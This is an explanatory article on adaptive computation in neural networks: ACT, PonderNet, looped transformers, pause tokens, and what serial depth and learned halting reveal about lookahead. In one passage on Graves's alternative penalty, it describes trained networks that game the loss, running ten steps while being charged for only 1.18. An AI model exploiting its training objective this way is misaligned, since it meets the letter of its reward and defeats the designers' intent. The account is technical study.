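# Extra computation steps in neural networks: adaptive computation time, recurrent depth and pause tokens

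## What is an extra computation step, and what would count as lookahead?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple numerical operations. Training on examples sets its adjustable constants, called weights. In a standard network, the designer fixes the amount of computation between input and output in advance, so easy and hard inputs of the same length go through the same number of operations. Some networks instead update their internal state several times on one input, send their results through the same layers again, or receive a few meaningless symbols before producing an output. An extra computation step is any such update of the internal state after the input is complete and before the output, beyond what the standard network would do.

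Extra steps often improve a network's results, but calling them "thinking" could mean very different things. The network might be computing where its options lead before choosing one, which is lookahead. It might be following some other step-by-step procedure, like the one schoolchildren use to add long numbers. Or the extra steps might help only because they allow more arithmetic.

The question of what counts as lookahead comes from the study of animals. Rats at a choice point sometimes stop and look back and forth, and the idea that they are thinking about the future dates to the 1930s, according to *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016). The debate is still open, because Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) found in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* that the left-right sweeps of brain activity that looked like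 the animal weighing two paths also occur where it can turn only one way.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers of fixed length, which it updates with each piece. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, writes this as

$$s_t = \mathcal{S}(s_{t-1}, W_x x_t), \qquad y_t = W_y s_t + b_y$$

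where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, $s_t$ the state, $y_t$ the output, $W_x$ and $W_y$ tables of weights and $b_y$ a constant. The function $\mathcal{S}$ is the same at every $t$. A recurrent network that has read a hundred inputs has applied one function a hundred times, each time to its own last result.

The parity task, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, suits this design well. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) define parity as 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even count, and they note that flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a network must read every bit. Graves calls the task trivial for a recurrent network that reads the bits in turn, because the network only needs an internal switch that flips whenever a one arrives. On the string 10110100, the switch starts at 0 and goes through 1, 1, 0,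 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The final 0 means that the number of ones is even.

Most current language models are transformers, which process their whole input in parallel. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each normally with its own weights. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in these proportions. A small feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately.

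Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, so a token's vector at any point is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layer 20 can therefore still use what layer 3 added, unless a layer in between removes it.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, appends it to the text and runs again. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think Before You Speak* that with K tokens so far, each layer computes exactly K vectors before token K+1 appears, however hard that token is to predict. A chain of thought is one way around this limit. The model writes out intermediate reasoning and reads it back as input, so a result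 from the last layer in one run can enter the first layer in the next.

### Serial depth and parallel width

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Parallel width is the number of operations a network can carry out side by side at one level of depth.

Parity can illustrate both depth and width. The XOR operation takes two bits and gives their parity. Computing the parity of 10110100 from left to right takes seven XORs, each using the previous result, so the depth is seven and the width is one. The bits can also be combined in pairs. Four XORs side by side give 1, 0, 1, 0; two more give 1, 1; and a final one gives 0. This takes seven operations and gives the same answer, but the depth is three and the width is four at the first level. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) relies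 on this kind of hierarchy of two-bit parities, which a model can learn in sequence. The difference in depth grows quickly with the number of bits. For 1,024 bits, the chain needs 1,023 levels and the tree needs ten.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, extend the idea to whole networks. They define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit, of reasonable size and with only simple operations on one or two numbers, that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so they calculate an upper bound from the network as it stands. Their example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer adds 2 to the depth, for a multiplication and a threshold function. The second adds 4, because it also needs two levels of addition to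 sum four numbers two at a time. The output adds 3, for a total depth of nine. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would increase the total by only two.

The condition on size rules out replacing a long computation with a giant lookup table that holds the right answer for every possible input. For parity, the table would double in size with each additional input bit.

A transformer is very wide in this sense, and its depth in a single pass depends mostly on the number of layers. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth of 4,490 at the maximum text length, and by their formula doubling the length adds 8. In a recurrent network, each additional token can lengthen the chain directly. Depth still seems to be limited in much the same way in the largest current transformers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*,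 Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measure the depth available between one piece of ordinary text output and the next, as a proxy for how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it down. They find that in models with public weights this depth mostly follows layer count and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's frontier models, including its 2026 flagship Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

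Parity needs less depth than the left-to-right procedure suggests. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can compute it for all lengths. They count how many single-bit flips change the output for an average string. For parity of n bits the number is n, but for any function a one-layer transformer can compute, it grows no faster than roughly the square root of n. Two layers are enough in principle for strings of any length, and four are enough under fairly realistic conditions. These proofs are about which weights exist, and training may never find them; transformers do struggle to generalise on parity. Still, because so few layers can be enough, an improvement on parity with extra steps doesn't by itself show that the added depth was necessary.

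Planning may be a harder case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theoretical result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing a sequence of actions under uncertainty. If some widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot, in general, solve planning problems in this model. A network with little serial depth should then struggle to do much lookahead in one pass, though plenty of depth would not guarantee any lookahead.

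### Where the extra steps go

In a recurrent network, the obvious place to add computation steps is between one input and the next. The state normally changes once per input, but Graves lets it change several times by applying the same $\mathcal{S}$ to its own result. The input stays the same except for a flag that marks the first update, and a learned rule determines when to stop. Graves chose not to give each added update its own weights because that would blur the difference between more steps and more parameters. That difference matters here too, because a network with more parameters can store more regardless of how many steps it takes.

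Recurrent depth, or looping, means feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block, in a transformer or any other layered network. Four passes through a block of six layers give a serial depth of 24 layers but use only six layers' weights.

Finally, one can add tokens before the answer. Goyal and colleagues append copies of a pause token, a special token whose vector is learned in training, and ignore the model's outputs until it has processed the last copy. With M pauses, each layer computes K+M vectors instead of K. The new token added only 1,024 parameters to their one-billion-parameter model, so the extra parameters can hardly explain a gain. Filler tokens are a cruder version. They are ordinary symbols, such as dots, that carry no information about the problem, and they are usually placed before the answer of a model not trained to use them.

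Pause tokens and a chain of thought both delay the answer, but only a chain of thought carries the result of earlier computation back to the first layer, because its words depend on what the model has just computed. A pause token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it mainly adds width and at best a little depth. The difference matters for parity, which no one-layer transformer can solve in a single pass. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that training can produce a one-layer transformer that solves it with a chain of thought. The written tokens record whether the count is odd or even, as the recurrent network's switch does.

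### What a gain could mean

Lookahead means working out the consequences of possible future actions or states and using them to choose the present output. A network whose state contains information about a likely future is not looking ahead in this sense if its output does not depend on that information.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that clearly looks ahead. It moves through a four-by-four grid maze and must return repeatedly to a goal it has found. At each turn it can either move or perform a rollout. In a rollout, the network samples an imagined action from its current tendencies, predicts where that action would lead, and continues from there for up to eight actions or until the imagined route reaches the goal. The route, and whether it reached the goal, then become additional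 input and can change the next real move. A rollout adds no outside information and takes 120 milliseconds of a 20-second episode, compared with 400 for a real move. The network learns through training when a rollout is worth the time. We know this is lookahead because Jensen and colleagues built the rollout in. Most networks with extra steps have no such component, so one would have to show that something similar had emerged from training.

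An iterative algorithm repeats a step on its own last result. Trying out routes in a maze is iterative and involves lookahead. Long addition is also iterative, since each column's sum uses the carry from the previous column, but it involves no lookahead because there are no options to compare and no future state to predict. One can also solve many mazes without lookahead, by repeatedly blocking off dead ends until only the route is left, rather than simulating a walk. So evidence that a network runs a step-by-step procedure does not show which procedure it is, even on a task that people solve by planning.

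The more deflationary reading is that extra steps help by adding capacity. They provide more operations, more non-linear transformations and more places to keep intermediate results, any of which can improve an answer even if the network represents nothing about the future. This reading overlaps with the previous one, since every algorithm needs operations. To treat it as a rival explanation is to claim that the same amount of computation would have helped about as much in some other arrangement.

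A gain can also come from a side effect of adding the steps. Training with delays may leave the network with better representations of its input, which help even when no delay follows. Extra tokens also give attention new positions to draw on, which changes how it weighs the old ones. Goyal and colleagues considered both possibilities, and also that blank tokens might do harm by drawing attention away from informative ones.

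Suppose a network receives a whole string of bits at once and gets the string's parity right more often when it has extra steps. The readings make different predictions.

Parity involves no actions or future states, so extra steps cannot be doing lookahead on this task. A large gain on parity would therefore prove that extra steps can help a great deal without lookahead, which is the main reason to consider the task.

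If the network runs an iterative algorithm, the number of steps it needs should rise with the number of bits. The rise should be proportional for a left-to-right scan and much slower for a tree. A network might also take four bits per step, so the exact slope is weak evidence. For a scan, some part of the state should hold the parity of the bits so far, and reversing that value halfway through should reverse the answer. A network trained on short strings should also solve longer ones if it gets more steps.

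If extra steps help only by adding capacity, a wider network, or one with more separate layers, should do as well with the same number of operations. We would have no reason to expect the useful number of steps to depend on the length of the string, or a network that succeeds on 16 bits to succeed on 64.

Removing the extra steps after training should reveal their side effects. Standard training methods struggle to learn parity from examples when the network must also discover which bits matter, so extra steps might help it find a good solution that it could then run without them. If blank tokens merely redirected attention, a few should help about as much as many, on both short and long strings.

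Five kinds of evidence bear on these predictions, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- Step counts show whether a network uses more steps on harder inputs, which fits an iterative algorithm but does not identify it.
- Controls with equal computation give a rival network the same number of operations in another arrangement, to see whether the gain depends on having them in sequence.
- Transfer to harder problems tests whether more steps let a network solve larger cases than it met in training, as a real procedure should and a store of memorised patterns should not.
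- Internal content is what researchers can decode from the state between steps, such as a running parity or a move that the network has yet to make.
- Interventions change that content and check whether the output changes accordingly, which is the most direct test of whether the network uses it.

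## How does a network learn when to stop computing?

Comparing the number of steps on easy and hard inputs only makes sense if the network can vary that number. An output that means "stop" would allow this, but it is hard to train. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. A step count cannot change slightly. It stays at four under any small change to the weights until it suddenly becomes three or five, so small changes don't show whether more or fewer steps would lower the loss. The two standard methods, adaptive computation time and PonderNet, avoid this problem by giving every step a fractional weight, though they use these step weights differently.

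### Adaptive computation time

Graves writes the repeated state update of adaptive computation time (ACT) as

$$s_t^1 = \mathcal{S}(s_{t-1}, x_t^1), \qquad s_t^n = \mathcal{S}(s_t^{n-1}, x_t^n) \ \text{ for } n > 1$$

The superscript $n$ is the number of the update on input $t$, and $x_t^n$ is that input together with the flag that marks the first update. After each update, the network uses the same output weights to compute a provisional output $y_t^n$.

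A single added unit, the halting unit, reads the current state and produces a number between 0 and 1:

$$h_t^n = \sigma(W_h s_t^n + b_h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into that range, and $W_h$ and $b_h$ are learned. The network adds up these halting values as it goes and stops at the first step where the total reaches $1-\varepsilon$:

$$N(t) = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_t^n \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big\}$$

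Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, as in Graves's experiments. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3. It passes 0.99 at the fourth step, so the network stops there. Without $\varepsilon$, every input would need at least two steps, because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

The halting values now become weights, which have to sum to one. Every step before the last keeps its halting value as its weight $p_t^n$, and the last step gets whatever is left, called the remainder:

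$$R(t) = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N(t)-1} h_t^n$$

In the example, the remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The fourth halting value, 0.5, only had to bring the total to the threshold, so any value of 0.19 or more would have given the same weights.

Finally, the network averages its states with these weights:

$$s_t = p_t^1 s_t^1 + p_t^2 s_t^2 + \dots + p_t^{N(t)} s_t^{N(t)}$$

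The network averages the provisional outputs in the same way to get the actual output $y_t$. If the four provisional outputs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, $y_t$ would be 0.56. The network starts on the next input from the averaged state.

Graves averages the states from all the steps, even though this dilutes the last one, because picking one step at random, with the weights as probabilities, would add noise to training. That noise would build up over a long sequence, where each stop affects everything after it. Averaging assumes that a mixture of two useful states is itself useful. Graves gives some reasons to think this is roughly true of neural networks, and he also expects training to put nearly all the weight on one step, which would make the assumption unimportant.

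### The price of a step

Without a penalty, a network trained this way tends to run for as long as it can. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost to the loss:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau \sum_t \big(N(t) + R(t)\big)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes computation. In the example, the ponder cost is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, so with $\tau$ at 0.01 it adds 0.042 to the loss.

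The remainder is included so that gradient descent can lower the cost. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applies the method to image recognition, points out that $N$ is constant except where it jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. But the remainder changes smoothly. Raising the third halting value from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the remainder from 0.2 to 0.1 and the cost from 4.2 to 4.1. If training keeps raising the first three values, their sum eventually reaches 0.99 and the network stops after the third step.

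At that point the cost drops suddenly. With a third value of 0.589, the total after three steps is 0.989, just short of the threshold, so the network takes a fourth step and the cost is 4.011. With 0.59, the network stops at step three. The remainder is then calculated from the first two values only, which makes it 0.6 and the cost 3.6. The output hardly changes, because the fourth step had a weight of only about 0.01. Graves ignores these jumps in training by treating $N$ as fixed and reducing $R$ everywhere. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, call this an ad hoc relaxation and note that the discontinuity prevents ACT from being used in some probabilistic models whose training needs a continuous objective.

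Treating $N$ as fixed also determines what the halting unit can learn from. The ponder cost pushes every halting value before the last one upwards with the same strength, $\tau$, and does not affect the last one. Suppose the network stops after four steps. Because the weights sum to one, any weight that step two gains has to come from step four, so the task loss raises the second halting value if step two gave a better result than step four. Step five has no influence because the network never ran it. ACT therefore gets a fairly direct training signal when it runs too long, but only an indirect one when it stops too soon. If late steps do better than early ones, the early halting values fall until the first four no longer add up to the threshold, and the network runs a fifth step.

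Choosing $\tau$ is the method's main practical difficulty. Graves reports that the behaviour is quite sensitive to it and that there is no obvious way to pick a good value. On his artificial tasks he searched a grid from 0.0001 to 1 and trained 20 networks at each value. One likely reason for the sensitivity is that an extra step may lower the loss by a similar amount on most inputs, so a small increase in $\tau$ can make the penalty outweigh that benefit on nearly all of them at once. *LT2* (2026), a paper on looped language models, describes small changes in the penalty switching a model from never stopping before the limit to stopping after one step on every token. The number of steps therefore depends on the penalty as well as the input, and only comparisons between inputs to the same network can reveal much about difficulty.

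To keep the network from running too many steps early in training, Graves sets a hard limit, 100 steps in most of his experiments, and starts the constant $b_h$ at 1. If the state contributes little at first, each halting value is about 0.73, so the network stops after two steps.

Graves also tried penalising the expected number of steps, which might seem more natural. He treated each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step if the network was still running, and used these probabilities to calculate the average stopping time. The networks learned to run for more steps than this penalty reflected. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and then produced a high value at the step where they actually stopped.

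Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is very close to 1. The chance of stopping at step one is 0.98 and the chance of stopping at step ten is 0.02, so the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The network runs ten steps but is penalized for only 1.18. Step ten has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the network can compensate by making the numbers in its state and output several hundred times larger at step ten than at step one. Under Graves's actual rule, the penalty for the same halting values is 10.02.

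### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, keep the repeated update and the halting unit but go back to the conditional reading of the halting value. In PonderNet, $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ given that the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1-\lambda_j)$$

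With the same four halting values as before, the network stops at step one with probability 0.1. To stop at step two, it must first get past step one, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. For step three it is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252, and for step four 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.189. These add up to 0.811, which leaves a probability of 0.189 that the network is still running after step four.

| Step | Halting value | Running total in ACT | Weight in ACT | Probability of stopping in PonderNet |
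|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.189 |
| Later | – | – | – | 0.189 |

If the maximum is four steps, one can either give the leftover probability to the last step, raising it to 0.378, or scale up all four probabilities so that they sum to one. For training, Banino and colleagues prefer to set the maximum by running the network until the probabilities add up to more than 0.95, which would take six steps if the halting values stayed at 0.5 after step four. Training can therefore include steps beyond the one at which the network would probably stop, and the network can learn whether they would have helped.

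The loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_n \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{y}_n$ the network's answer at step $n$. In the first term, PonderNet scores the answer at each step and averages the scores, whereas ACT averages the answers and scores the result. This can make a large difference. Say the correct answer is 5 and a network gives 0 at step one and 10 at step two, with equal weights. ACT averages these to 5, and the squared error is zero. In PonderNet each answer has a squared error of 25, and so does the average. A network trained with ACT may therefore have no single step whose answer is usable by itself. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, call the two versions the mixture loss and the per-step loss, and they point out that the mixture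 loss never scores the one state at which a network would stop.

Scoring each step separately also closes the loophole that Graves found. A network that put a probability of 0.98 on step one would have to give a good answer there, because enlarging the numbers at step ten could not make up for a bad one.

The probability $p_n$ determines both how often the network stops at step $n$ and how much training that step gets. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this is true of halting in looped models generally. A step where the network rarely stops gets little training, so its answers may stay poor, which makes the network even less likely to stop there.

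The second term of the loss addresses this. It does not charge for steps as such. It compares the network's stopping probabilities with a fixed distribution $p_G$, the prior, which is geometric: the chance of stopping is the same, $\lambda_p$, at every step the network reaches. With $\lambda_p$ at 0.2, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, with an average of five steps if there is no limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

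$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G) = \sum_n p_n \log \frac{p_n}{p_G(n)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the example with a maximum of four steps, using natural logarithms, it is about 0.21 when $\lambda_p$ is 0.2 and about 0.65 when $\lambda_p$ is 0.5, because the second prior puts much more probability on stopping early. The constant $\beta$, which is 0.01 in the experiments, weights the divergence.

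The divergence pulls the average number of steps towards $1/\lambda_p$ and encourages the network to keep some probability on every step, so training keeps trying different stopping times. It also penalises stopping too reliably at step one, which ACT never does. Banino and colleagues argue that $\lambda_p$ is easier to choose than $\tau$ because it corresponds to an expected number of steps, and they report that their results depend on it much less. Figurnov and colleagues had used a geometric prior four years earlier, cut off at a maximum number of steps and chosen to match the penalty in ACT.

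Once trained, PonderNet halts after each step with probability $\lambda_n$ and returns only that step's answer. On the example input, with a maximum of four steps, it would take between one and four steps, with an average of 2.9. ACT would always take four. Figurnov and colleagues offer a deterministic alternative, stopping as soon as the halting probability exceeds 0.5. None of the example's four halting probabilities does, so their network would go on to a fifth step.

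### Halting for each token separately

Graves's network reads one input at a time, so each input has its own number of steps, but a transformer processes all its tokens in parallel. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) combined Graves's halting method with a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly to every token. Each token has its own halting value and running total.

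On each pass, the model uses attention to update the vector of every token that is still running with information from the other tokens, and adds a new halting value to that token's total. A token halts when its total crosses the threshold. After that, the model copies the token's vector unchanged from one pass to the next, and other tokens can still attend to it. Suppose three tokens halt after two, three and six passes. The first token's vector stays the same from the third pass on, but the third token can still use it through the sixth pass. The process stops when every token has halted or the model reaches a fixed limit on the number of passes.

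The code in the paper's appendix departs from this description in two ways. It keeps updating the vectors of halted tokens, which the other tokens still use, and freezes only a separate blend of each token's results. It also computes the blend differently from Graves, by adding the new vector multiplied by its weight $p$ to the previous blend multiplied by $1-p$ at each pass. With weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the fourth pass still contributes 0.2, but the third contributes 0.32, the second 0.144 and the first only about 0.03. The remaining weight of about 0.30 falls on the blend's starting value, which is zero. Late passes therefore count for more relative to early ones than in the original algorithm.

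Halting each token separately shows which tokens get the most computation. It saves less computation than the step counts might suggest, because the process runs until the slowest token halts, and halted tokens save computation only if the program can skip them. Banino and colleagues prefer one halting decision for the whole input. They argue that attention already lets a network handle a sequence as a unit, so the network might as well stop as a unit.

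### Learned halting in 2025 and 2026

Recent looped language models mostly use PonderNet's probabilities but replace the random draw with a threshold. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Ouro, a family of models that run their layers up to four times. After each loop, a halting unit, here called an exit gate, gives a probability of stopping, and the model exits once the cumulative probability reaches a chosen threshold. For the example values, the cumulative probabilities after the first three loops are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.622, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model at loop three, while a threshold of 0.9 makes it run all four.

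A model that stops at a threshold therefore doesn't take the number of steps its halting probabilities predict. In the example, the expected number is 2.9, but with a threshold of 0.9 the model always takes four. Wu and colleagues give another example, in which a token's expected number of loops is 3.7 out of a possible eight. The token has a 0.18 probability of halting on the last loop, so the total is only 0.82 after seven loops, and with a threshold of 0.9 it runs all eight.

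Ouro also uses a different prior. Zhu and colleagues explain that without one, a model tends to always use the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the model assigns them more probability. They then receive more training, which improves them further. A geometric prior would prevent this by favouring early exits. They chose a uniform prior, which gives every loop the same probability, because they wanted the exit to depend on the difficulty of the input, without a built-in preference for less computation.

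In a second stage of training, they freeze the language model and train only the gate, using the measured benefit of each loop. If loop $t$ lowered the loss by $I$ compared with the loop before, the target probability of continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and an improvement of zero gives 0.44. Zhu and colleagues count any worsening as zero improvement, so the target never falls below 0.44, which is only a weak signal to stop.

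This signal depends only on the most recent loop, but a loop that doesn't lower the loss may still prepare for one that does. Suppose the loss is 1.0 after each of the first two loops and 0.6 after the third. Ouro's signal slightly favours stopping at loop two. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a halting unit to predict whether any later loop would lower the loss by more than a set margin, so in this case the training target at loop two is to continue. The method uses no step penalty and no prior, because the target already marks when further loops stop helping.

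For puzzles with one right answer, a network can learn when to stop from whether its answers are correct. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network for tasks such as Sudoku that works in segments and can revise its answer after each one. An added output estimates two values, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values as estimated after the next segment. The network halts when the value for halting exceeds the value for continuing, except that in some training runs it must first complete a randomly chosen minimum number of segments. The value for continuing is a kind of forecast of whether the network's own later answer will be right. Learning it is not lookahead, because the network does not have to represent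 any future state of the puzzle.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) notes that this model stops early only during training, to move on to a new example sooner, and runs all 16 segments when tested. Estimating the value of continuing also requires an extra run of the network at every training step. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model drops that estimate and keeps only a prediction of whether the current answer is right, stopping when the answer is more likely right than wrong. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that its model also works about as well with the halting value alone as with both values.

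Some looped models have no trained halting unit. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) lists several signals that can be read from a trained model instead, such as its confidence in the leading answer or how much its predictions changed between one loop and the next. The model stops when its confidence is high enough or the change is small enough. Pagadala also notes that Ouro's released code always computes every loop and uses the gate only to choose which loop's result to read out for each token, so an early "exit" changes the answer but saves no computation.

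## Does computing longer on harder inputs show that a network is working something out?

A network that takes more steps on harder inputs may be running a procedure that needs them. Graves interpreted several of his results this way in 2016, and his addition networks seemed to add much as people do on paper. Two years later, a control experiment showed that networks could solve two of his tasks in far fewer steps than the obvious procedures need.

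### Graves's experiments

Graves compared recurrent networks with and without ACT on four artificial tasks and one text task. Three of the artificial tasks pack a whole sequence into a single input vector, so a network that updates its state once per input has to process the whole sequence in one step. Graves chose this format to favour ACT. His error rates for the artificial tasks are the share of examples with any mistake in the output.

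In the parity task, the network had to tell whether the number of 1s in an input with 64 positions was odd. A random number of positions, from 1 to 64, held bits (1 or −1), and the rest held 0. Without ACT, the error rate was almost 40% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the average was below 5%. In the successful networks with intermediate penalties, the number of steps rose roughly linearly with the number of bits, and generally faster when the penalty was lower. Some networks with the lowest penalties used many more steps beyond about 32 bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm.

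A network that scanned the bits one at a time would need one step per bit whatever the penalty, which does not fit the varying slopes. Graves speculated that a higher penalty leads networks to compute the parity of a larger chunk of bits in each step and then combine the results, but the step counts alone cannot confirm this.

In the logic task, each input vector listed between one and ten logic gates. Each gate took the two most recent bits and produced a new one, and the network had to carry the final bit over to the next vector. For this and the remaining tasks, Graves used an LSTM, a recurrent network with added memory cells. The error was around 20% without ACT and practically zero with ACT and penalties of 0.01 or less. The networks with the lowest penalties clustered around five to six steps, close to the average number of gates, which suggests that they processed one gate per step.

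The suggestion looks weaker when the inputs are separated by difficulty. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, and the number of steps rose steadily only between five and ten gates. Graves proposed that the networks learn to evaluate up to five gates as one composite operation and switch to an iterative algorithm beyond that. The errors of networks without ACT also rise sharply after five gates, which supports his explanation, but it is still unclear why a single gate should take so many steps.

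Addition gave the clearest result. The network received up to five numbers, each with one to five digits, and had to output the running total after each number from the second onwards. Graves reports that ACT solved the task perfectly at every penalty he tried. The number of steps rose about linearly with the number of digits, by close to one step per digit in the most efficient networks, as he expected of efficient long addition.

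For sorting, the network read between 2 and 15 random numbers one at a time and then had to list their positions, from the smallest number to the largest. ACT reduced the error from around 12% to around 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. The steps per input grew more slowly than the length of the list. In efficient sorting methods, the operations per number grow like $\log N$ for a list of $N$ numbers, but Graves found it unclear whether his networks followed that curve. Most of the extra steps came in a burst near the end of the list, presumably when the network made most of its comparisons. Graves didn't compare these networks with one that used nine times the computation in some other way, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on choosing when to use it.

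### Pauses in Wikipedia text

When a network predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, its error was about the same with and without ACT. It took far fewer extra steps than on the artificial tasks, but they followed a regular pattern, with more steps at the spaces between words and more still at commas and full stops. Graves guessed that the network used these steps to predict the next chunk of text, such as a word or sentence, and compared this to people's pauses in reading experiments.

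The pauses do not simply follow uncertainty. The network was bad at predicting the digits of two ID numbers, as any network would be, but it spent no extra steps on them. Full stops are the opposite case. The next character is nearly always a space, so the network hardly needs extra steps to predict it, and any benefit must come later. (After a space, the next character is the first letter of a word, which is hard to predict, so a pause there may just help with the immediate output.)

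However, the network could also use the steps at a full stop to deal with the sentence that has just ended, for instance by clearing details it no longer needs from its state. To test Graves's guess, one could train a simple decoder to predict the next few words from the network's state, once before the pause and once after it. If the guess is right, the decoder should do better after the pause, and the gain should be larger than from the same number of steps forced on the network mid-sentence. One could then cut the pause short and check whether the network's predictions in the next sentence get worse. Even if both tests succeeded, they would show preparation for later outputs, not lookahead in the strict sense, because the output at the full stop is a space whatever the next sentence contains.

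### A fixed number of repeats

ACT gives a network more updates per input and lets the number of updates vary. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these two changes with a network called Repeat-RNN. It updates its state a fixed number of times on every input and passes on the last state, with no halting unit or averaging. They tested it on Graves's parity and addition tasks and counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

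| Network | Updates per input, parity | Training steps to solve parity | Updates per input, addition | Training steps to solve addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | not solved | 1 | not solved |
| ACT, τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | not solved | 1.01 | not solved |
| ACT, τ = 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.005 | 2.03 | 356,000 | 6.74 | 988,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.001 | 2.04 | 55,000 | 11.91 | not solved |
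| Fixed repeats | 2 | 22,000 | 2 | not solved |
| Fixed repeats | 3 | 49,000 | 3 | 997,000 |
| Fixed repeats | 5 | 27,000 | 5 | 514,000 |
| Fixed repeats | 8 | 26,000 | 8 | 576,000 |

Two updates were enough for parity and three for addition, and the best fixed networks learned faster than the best ACT networks. ACT also failed on addition at two of the four penalties, although Graves had reported success at every penalty he used. Fojo and colleagues trained with a higher learning rate and without his parallel setup, which may explain the difference. They give only one training time for each setting, so small gaps between settings mean little.

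Two updates rule out a bit-by-bit procedure for parity. A left-to-right scan of 64 bits needs 63 XOR operations in sequence, and even a tree of two-bit XORs needs six levels. Each update must therefore handle many bits at once, which a network with 128 units can do. Suppose 64 of the units each detect whether one position holds a 1. That takes one update. In the next update, the other 64 units count, with unit $k$ switching on if at least $k$ of the detectors are on. The output adds the counting units with alternating signs:

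$$1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + \dots$$

with one term for each unit that is on. Three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, four give 0, and so on, so the result is the parity. Nobody has shown that the trained networks use this particular solution, but it shows that a recurrent network can solve the task in two updates by counting in parallel, without keeping a running parity.

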